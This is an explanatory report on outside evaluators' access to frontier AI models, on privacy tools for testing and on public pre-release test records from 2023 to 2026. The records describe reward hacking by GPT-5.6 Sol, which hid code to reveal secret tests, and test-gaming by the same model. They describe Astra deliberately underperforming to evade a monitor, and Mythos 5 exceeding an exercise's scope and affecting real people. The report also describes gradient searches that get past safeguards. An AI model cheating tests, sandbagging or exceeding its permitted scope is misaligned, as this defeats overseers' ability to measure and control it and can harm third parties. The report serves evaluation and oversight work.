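An evaluator with good questions and a reliable grader can still miss a dangerous ability if the developer gives them too little access to the model. Most outside tests of leading models run through an API, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Developers decide who gets access and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and researchers who probe a model can lose access or face legal threats.

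### Access to the model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what evaluators can do with a model from what the developer tells them about it and how long they have to test it.

Model access ranges from black-box through grey-box to white-box. Under this scheme, evaluators who can fine-tune a model on their own data have grey-box access. With white-box access, they can also choose the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise.

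To interpret what they see, evaluators need information about the training data, the planned deployment, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. For example, GPT-4 once drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that this is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings. Similarly, an evaluator who knows nothing about the training data may be unable to tell whether a model worked out a dangerous procedure or recalled it.

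With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline by reducing the number of runs needed, but evaluators also need time to use it. Information can't replace model access either. For example, a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, is very hard to find from outputs even with all the training data.

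### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Working days | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Outputs, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a version without safety training, and filters that can be switched off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, a summary of internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
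| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus tool settings and the methods behind internal test results | At least 20 | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, a choice of loss function and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the test results |

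At AL1, evaluators can look for dangerous abilities and obvious weaknesses by trying many prompts. At AL2, they can also retrain the model, measure its behaviour more precisely and attack its filters with some knowledge of how they respond. At AL3, they can examine what happens inside the model and check the developer's claims against its own records.

The labels are a little misleading. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as black-box access with minimal information, but it includes a version of the model without safety training and the design of the filters, which many outsiders would want. They also write that AL1 evaluators lack the time to design their own tests, although AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 working days. Some evaluators have had less than a week, so their access fell short of even AL1. Developers and evaluators should therefore report the three aspects separately,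 since a single label could hide a very short test.

### What each kind of access adds

**A version without safeguards** helps evaluators tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it, and comparing it with the ordinary version shows how well the safeguards work. Access to the model's written reasoning may also reveal that it had an answer but withheld it. Reading the reasoning isn't enough by itself, though, because OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes when Astra was trying to avoid detection.

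**Log-probabilities** make measurements more precise. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these numbers. With them, an evaluator can read off the chance of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question without asking it repeatedly. The benefit follows from the formula for the variance of an average score:

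variance = (B + W ÷ k) ÷ n

Here n is the number of questions and k is the number of tries at each. B is the variance between questions in the chance of a correct answer, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 50. B, the variance in these chances across questions, is then 0.04, and W, the average variance between tries at the same question, is 0.17. With one try per question, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Log-probabilities remove W, which cuts the margin to about 4 points. Without log-probabilities, an evaluator who tried each question once would need about 525 questions to be as precise.

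Log-probabilities can also reveal rare behaviour. An evaluator can calculate the chance that the model would write a particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, an evaluator who could only sample outputs would need about 300,000 tries to be 95% sure of seeing the sentence at least once. But the model could express the same content in many other ways, so the calculation gives only a lower limit on the chance of harm. The calculation is also less useful for models that reason at length, because the answer depends on the reasoning, which the evaluator still has to sample.

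**Fine-tuning** lets evaluators see what a model could do after someone has altered it. If a model fails a task but does well after a short round of training, it may have had the ability all along, or the training examples may have taught it. An evaluator can check by giving the same training to an older model known to lack the ability. If the older model improves as much, the examples probably taught the ability to both models.

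**Activations** are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations in examples of honest answers from those in dishonest ones. If the probe detects the dishonest pattern while a model is failing a test of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator has reason to suspect sandbagging. This isn't proof, because the probe may have learned some other difference between its examples, such as their subject.

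**Gradients** show how a model's output would change if its inputs or internal values changed slightly. Evaluators can use them to search automatically for inputs that get past the model's safeguards, which is much faster than guessing.

### How much more deeper access reveals

Several experiments have compared ordinary prompts with attacks that change a model's internal values or weights. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 work by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues as evidence that such attacks can uncover dangerous abilities that prompts do not reveal.

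Evaluators with white-box access can also run every black-box test, so it would be surprising if they found less. It would be more useful to know how much the deeper access adds in the time available, but Charnock and colleagues don't quantify this. The experiments also used open models, and as of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed one.

Published results show how much can depend on the simplest form of extra access, the ability to turn safeguards off. Astra received two TroubleshootingBench scores, 15 points apart, where testing a version that never refused would have given a single score. An outsider without access to Seedance 2.0's filters can't tell how harmful the videos it did not produce would have been.

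Too little access can also make a reassuring result hard to interpret. Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, warned that its preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

A developer could measure the value of deeper access by planting a known weakness in a model and giving the model to two outside teams for the same four weeks, one with AL1 access and the other with AL2. Several such trials would show how often teams with each level of access found the weakness and how many false alarms they raised.

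Findings from deeper access are not always relevant to a release. If users can't fine-tune a hosted model, an ability that appears only after retraining matters mainly if someone steals the weights or the developer later offers fine-tuning. Evaluators should therefore say who could exploit each weakness they report.

### Access to models that do not produce text

Much of the AL1 to AL3 list is written for language models. For a DNA or protein model, the probability of a sequence is often the main output. The Evo 2 team used these probabilities in its safety checks, which it could not have run through an interface that returned only newly generated sequences. Log-probabilities, which are optional for testing a chatbot, are therefore a basic requirement for testing many biological models.

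Many image and video generators use diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a picture, so they have no next-token probabilities. Control over the starting noise would be more useful to evaluators, who could then more easily reproduce a result or change one part of a request at a time. If a video was missing, access to the filters' responses would show whether a filter had blocked it or the generator had failed.

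Few APIs accept sound, pictures and text together, which limited Pan and colleagues to Google's closed models. To test a robot model, evaluators also need the control software that turns its outputs into movement, because that software may set its own limits on speed and force.

### The EU Code of Practice and AEF-1

Companies can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, according to the European Commission.

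Companies that sign this chapter of the Code promise evaluators adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, raw output scores, the model's written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. It does not specify which risks call for which kind of access.

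Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code but accept that other readings are possible. A stricter reading is at least as plausible, because the Code also requires evaluations and elicitation to be at least state of the art. If evaluators need fine-tuning to meet that standard, AL1 access would not be enough. The Code's definition of best practice is also a weak safeguard because it depends on what developers accept, so developers who all offered little access could describe that as best practice.

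The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations and asks for adequate computing and engineering support. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. They must also tell the EU's AI Office what access they gave, which could let officials compare companies.

A developer must get an outside evaluation unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

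The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025) sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues report. Where relevant, evaluators should also receive the model's standing instructions, internal test results, known weaknesses and information about its training. They should be able to fine-tune the model if its users can.

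AEF-1 bases the level of access required on the question being tested, which is more sensible than requiring the same level for every evaluation. An evaluator can use an ordinary API to check whether a chatbot refuses a set of simple harmful requests, but needs much more access to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. However, the standard leaves what counts as "sufficient" access open to dispute. Evaluators could reduce this problem by stating which conclusions their access did not allow them to draw.

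### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving third parties access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, sets out the security risks. Google supported the project, which drew on the views of 39 experts, including evaluators and people from AI companies.

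The most serious commercial risk is the theft of a model's weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and its weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Thieves can run a stolen model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Trade secrets can leak even if the weights never leave the developer. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained a competing model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation that requires only black-box access. Log-probabilities reveal more, and researchers have used them to work out part of a commercial model's internal structure. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

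A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and so could a criminal who stole an evaluator's password. Evaluators also build up records of prompts that defeat the safeguards, which would be useful to attackers.

The last objection is that providing access takes staff time and that a 20-day test could delay the release. Developers need people to set up secure access, supervise it and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. If the developer keeps improving the model during the test, the evaluators may test a different version from the one released.

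Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical and that not all their examples involve evaluators. The LLaMA leak is the closest example, but Meta had let the model leave its own computers. Developers can now give grey-box access and even some white-box access through an API, without handing over the weights. They can also use temporary accounts, keep logs and limit evaluators' access to what each test requires. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) also recommends controlled access to a model's internals, with several layers of protection against insiders and cyberattacks.

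Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading developers. Their conclusion is reasonable because developers have already offered outsiders fine-tuning, log-probabilities and some sampling controls. AL3 calls for more caution, since activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct a model. Delay is harder to address than theft because security measures also take staff time. Developers could reduce delays by agreeing terms in advance, appointing one person to work with evaluators and sharing earlier versions of the model during training.

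### What evaluators need to keep secret

Evaluators have secrets of their own. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with four sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem if both sides need something that the other wants to hide:

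P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The symbols mean that each pair of sets shares at least one item. For example, the evaluator may need activations that the owner considers secret. The owner may not need the evaluator's questions, but it wants to check that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. If it checks by watching the tests, it sees the questions.

Evaluators hide their questions mainly to keep them out of training data. Some questions about weapons or cyberattacks would also be dangerous if they leaked. The scoring method may need to stay secret too. If a developer knows that a filter is scored only on the share of harmful requests it catches, they can get a perfect score by making it block everything.

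Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer could have one version tested and release another without any such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. A neutral identification number for each version would make a switch easier to detect without revealing how the model works, provided that someone could verify the number.

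An API does little to keep an evaluator's test data private, because the developer can record everything that passes through it. Some developers offer not to store the data, but outsiders can't easily check whether they have. Compliance with the EU Code's ban on storing test data is just as hard to check. Because the questions could be recorded, the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one.

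Evaluators can also find less when they keep their methods secret from the developer. After an early outside audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues respond that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators could also ask for the developer's advice while exploring the model and keep a separate set of questions secret for the final score.

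### Running a test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip. It is designed so that even the computer's owner can't read the data inside. In principle, an enclave could run a test without revealing the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test and on which results it may release.
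2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of it. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions, so that only this enclave can unlock them.
4. The enclave unlocks both, runs the model on the questions and grades the answers.
5. The enclave releases only the agreed results, such as a score and its margin of error, and deletes everything else.

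Both sides have to check the rule about results closely. A size limit protects the model's weights much better than the test questions. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes if each weight takes two bytes. A one-megabyte results file could hold only a tiny fraction of that, but it could easily hold all 156 questions of a test such as TroubleshootingBench.

Trask and colleagues demonstrated a private evaluation using secure enclaves in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as an early proof of concept that could only run benchmarks. The evaluation revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, but not its weights. Charnock and colleagues add that all the parties had to be online at the same time.

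Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove that it ran a certain test on a certain model without revealing the weights. However, the auditing systems that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed all assume that the developer can see the test, so they keep the weights private but not the test. Privacy tools of this kind also need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them widely.

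A leading model would raise further problems. It runs on many chips, so the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Testing an agent also requires a sandbox and tools, which give both sides far more code to check. Exploratory work is hard to do this way because researchers choose each experiment after seeing the last result, so they can't list in advance everything they will need to see. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into earlier enclave designs.

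Sound and video are harder to evaluate in an enclave. If only a score may leave, a program inside has to do the grading, and automated graders miss many of the harmful clips that people catch. Enclaves are therefore most promising for text or biological benchmarks with known answers. For generated video, evaluators would need to let approved people watch the clips, and those people would learn something about both the test and the model.

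A trusted third party could hold both sides' secrets and run the test without any new technology. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would need to agree on someone competent and neutral.

Developers can also bring evaluators into their offices and give them access similar to an employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to such embedded assessments in 2026, after short trials at both companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and the developer could remove only sensitive information.

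When evaluators work on site, the developer keeps physical control over its secrets, but the evaluator's hidden test set gets little protection because the questions still run on the developer's computers. On-site work is better suited to checking how a company monitors and restricts its own AI agents, which outsiders can hardly assess through an API. Embedded staff could examine the company's practices while an enclave or third party runs the hidden test questions.

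### Open-weight models

For an open-weight model, outsiders can get most of this access by downloading the files. They can read activations, calculate gradients and fine-tune the model to remove its safety training. If they run the tests on their own computers, the developer never sees the questions. They don't have to accept the developer's terms for each test, but they need enough computing power to run the model.

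Access to the weights still falls slightly short of AL3 because it doesn't include the training data or the developer's internal test reports. Evaluators may therefore be unable to tell whether a model has reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it.

The greater problem is that outsiders usually get the weights on the day of release, too late for their findings to prevent it. If they discover a dangerous ability a week later, the developer can warn people and change its next model, but it can't recall the copies already downloaded. Their work still helps people who are building defences and researchers who are developing methods for closed models.

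Developers could solve much of this by giving evaluators the weights before release. Trade secrets are less of a concern than usual, since the developer plans to publish the weights anyway. Security would still matter for the most capable models, because the tests might show that the developer should not publish the weights. Evaluators could work with those models' weights on the developer's premises.

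Tests before an open-weight release should include fine-tuning, which AL1 does not include. The EU Code requires evaluators' elicitation to at least match what likely misusers could do, and misusers of an open-weight model can retrain it as much as their money and skill allow.

A developer could also release the model through an API first and publish the weights only after outside evaluators had retrained and tested it. Users would get the model just as early, and the developer could still withdraw it if the evaluators found a serious problem.

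## Records of tests carried out before release, 2023 to 2026

Outside evaluators have tested leading language models before release since 2023, and government bodies now do so regularly. Only some of these tests have published accounts. The fullest accounts describe the evaluators' access, methods and findings, but they seldom show that a test changed a developer's plans. The developer often had a right to approve the text.

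### From GPT-4 to the CAISI agreements

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023 in partnership with both companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists GPT-4o, in August 2024, as the next evaluation. From then until April 2025, METR published eight evaluations, six with the developer's cooperation and two, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without it. METR also tests models after release, so the list is not a count of pre-release tests. It takes no payment, but companies supply access and computing credit for the tests.

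Other early tests were shorter or shallower. In 2024, Google gave outside groups black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and let them turn off its safety filters. Some groups worked full time, while others worked one to three days a week.

Britain set up the body now called UK AISI in 2023, and the US government founded its own AI Safety Institute under an executive order of the same year. In 2024 the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out other leading developers.

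The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI. People expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of DeepSeek. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated terms.

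NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other government agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

The figure of 40 tests shows little beyond CAISI's considerable experience. NIST does not name the models or give any findings, and the agreements also cover testing after release, so the total may include some of those tests. Readers of the announcement cannot tell how many of the 40 led a developer to delay a model or add a safeguard.

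### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, is one of the most detailed public records. It came out on 26 June, about two weeks before the model's general release. OpenAI provided the final version through an API, along with a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. It also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and instructions for running the model in Codex, its software for coding agents. This is close to AL1, the lowest access level described earlier, but METR doesn't say how many days it had.

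METR set out to measure the model's time horizon on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to results on tasks of many lengths:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person would need, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

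The estimate depended on how METR counted cheating attempts, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, it hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
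| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

If we take β as 1 for illustration, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete a 40-hour task 22% of the time, while one with a horizon of 270 hours would complete it 87% of the time.

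A model that reads the hidden tests can score well without doing the work, so counting cheats as successes is a poor guide to what it could do elsewhere. Counting them as failures gives the lowest estimate, which could be too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of that estimate is more than five working years because little data was left to show where success drops to one half.

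METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This may well have been the best judgment available, but METR's test gave much less independent evidence on this question than the term "outside test" suggests.

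METR also thought that OpenAI would probably notice more serious problems, such as systematic power-seeking, because the model's cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had found and shared other incidents from its own use of the model. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI catches clumsy misconduct, but weaker evidence that it would catch careful misconduct, as OpenAI's later sandbagging test of Astra showed. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them.

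The post gives no sign that METR's findings changed the release. The government delayed the release over security concerns that METR's test was not designed to examine.

### Apollo Research and UK AISI

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also examined GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging. In one test, the model tried to work out what Apollo was measuring and adjust its behaviour to suit. According to the trade publication Forkast, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of the samples where it did this, so the strategy did not work.

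A wrong guess is only partly reassuring, because the model was still responding to an imagined test instead of doing the task. Its answers are therefore a poor guide to how it would behave with an ordinary user. A model that guessed better could also pass the same test without being any safer. METR also saw the model reason a good deal about its test environment.

UK AISI's cyber test of Claude Mythos 5, which it reported on 4 August 2026, produced a much clearer finding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the set-up. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a common security exercise called capture the flag. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models and had deliberately left internet access on, as they normally did then.

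In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of the runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. At that rate, a tester who made only ten runs would have about a 10% chance of seeing no such behaviour. The model had its safeguards off and could access the internet, so these runs don't measure the rate for ordinary users.

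The clearest known consequence was that UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. The test could not have kept Mythos 5 off the market altogether, because the model was already available by June, two months before the report. UK AISI and Anthropic later published separate investigations of the incident, so readers can compare an evaluator's account with a developer's, which is rarely possible.

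No comparable record from METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI or CAISI appears to be public for a video generator, a model of biological sequences or a robot model. METR has tested GPT-4o, which handles speech as well as text, but METR's main tests are software tasks, which would not show whether a synthetic voice could deceive anyone. For non-text models, the public mostly has to rely on developers' own reports, such as OpenAI's system cards for Sora.

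### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some outside reviewers check a developer's argument instead of testing a model directly. Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report on the models it has released and those it uses internally. The August 2026 edition covered the period to 15 July and raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

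Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the harm if something did go wrong. The report also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

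Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

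The reasons behind METR's agreement with Anthropic matter more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because its training worked, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too. But if it is safe because it can't do enough damage, the argument for safety weakens with each gain in ability.

Anthropic had also given the reviewers an internal version of the report, with examples that it left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even careful readers of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. This is unusually direct evidence that withholding material can mislead people even if everything published is true.

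Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its systems without inspecting the systems themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

METR had much more access for its next two publications, which both appeared on 5 November and concern the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the previous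 edition, from February, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

The second November publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of deeper access. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders had good reason to want to see it.

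The lightweight October review had no redactions, while the assessment with far more access had many. Two cases don't prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because the more an evaluator sees inside a company, the more of its evidence consists of trade secrets. In November, METR did obtain one useful protection, which was permission to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

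### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on new models covers their ability to carry out cyberattacks and find software flaws. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Agencies may share the assessments with developers where appropriate. Like other hidden tests, the benchmark will be hard for outsiders to check for mistakes.

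Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides can choose together. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though some news reports described them as coming before public release. A developer that releases a model in stages could therefore give the government more than 30 days before the public gets it.

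Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, about the minimum that Charnock and colleagues suggest for AL1. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a review could be much shorter and still comply.

A test of cyber ability also can't identify other dangers. The framework would not cover a DNA model that could help design a pathogen, or a video generator that produced convincing impersonations, unless it also had advanced cyber abilities. CAISI can still test such models under its own agreements.

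Participation is voluntary. The Federal Register text states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking work will have.

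### The unpublished framework

The deadline of 1 August passed without a public announcement. On 4 August, officials showed the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to CBS News, the White House completed the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September.

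The review will reportedly apply only to closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP that credits Axios with the report, suggests that officials exempted open models to help the United States compete with China.

That exemption is easier to defend for Chinese models than for American ones. Chinese developers would be unlikely to join a voluntary American review, and CAISI can download their weights and test them after release, as it could with DeepSeek's. But the framework also exempts American open-weight models, whose release a developer can't undo if testers later find a danger. It also puts the whole burden of review on developers of closed models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said on LinkedIn that this "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

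### How voluntary the reviews were

Events in June made the reviews look less voluntary than the order's text suggests. According to Forlini, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned.

That month, officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before a wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model was about as capable as Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard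 Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the arrangement the company preferred for the long term. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Unlike METR's test, the government's review clearly affected how OpenAI released the model. METR's method and figures are public, but the public has no comparable account of what the government tested or found.

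OpenAI was already working with officials before the action against Anthropic, so that action can't fully explain its cooperation. Still, a developer that has seen a rival's models leave the market has a strong reason to accept a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The law doesn't go that far, but his description reflects the pressure developers face. Google also gave the government early access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July.

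### The dispute over British access

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and limited the model to organisations in the United States.

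The American concern has some merit for models that can find unknown flaws in software, because attackers could use a model leaked during a foreign test before American agencies had repaired their systems. But if the US review took the full 30 days and UK AISI then ran an in-depth round of tests lasting several weeks, the developer would have to wait nearly two months or release the model without the British results. Testing at the same time would avoid that choice and give the developer two independent opinions.

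The US government reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing models before release and said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest ones.

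Narayan was more careful about how long this would last, saying in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI has staff, money and years of experience, but it still lost access to a model because of one request from another government, and better tests can't fix that kind of weakness.

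### What testers should keep secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions and for detailed results that could show attackers which methods work. Confidentiality can also encourage developers to share more. METR thinks it is valuable for companies to be able to share technical details with evaluators in confidence, and reasonable for companies to check a report for trade secrets before publication.

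Secret rules are much harder to justify. A company needs to know which models are eligible, how long a review takes and who decides, and publishing this information wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. In the Semafor report, people in the industry feared that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House may have had security reasons for withholding some parts, but it could have published the rest.

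A third question is how much of the evidence behind a result to publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. She thinks outsiders should be able to read the evidence and decide for themselves.

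Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn in detail how their competitors handle the same safety problems, which they rarely discuss in private, for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

Her last point is the most persuasive, because an evaluator's reputation otherwise depends on conclusions that nobody can check. Anthropic's August report gives a small example of what outside readers can add. Most coverage focused on the new misalignment rating, but The Next Web thought a later disclosure was more serious. For about 11 months, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats. Readers could disagree about which was more serious only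 because Anthropic had published both facts.

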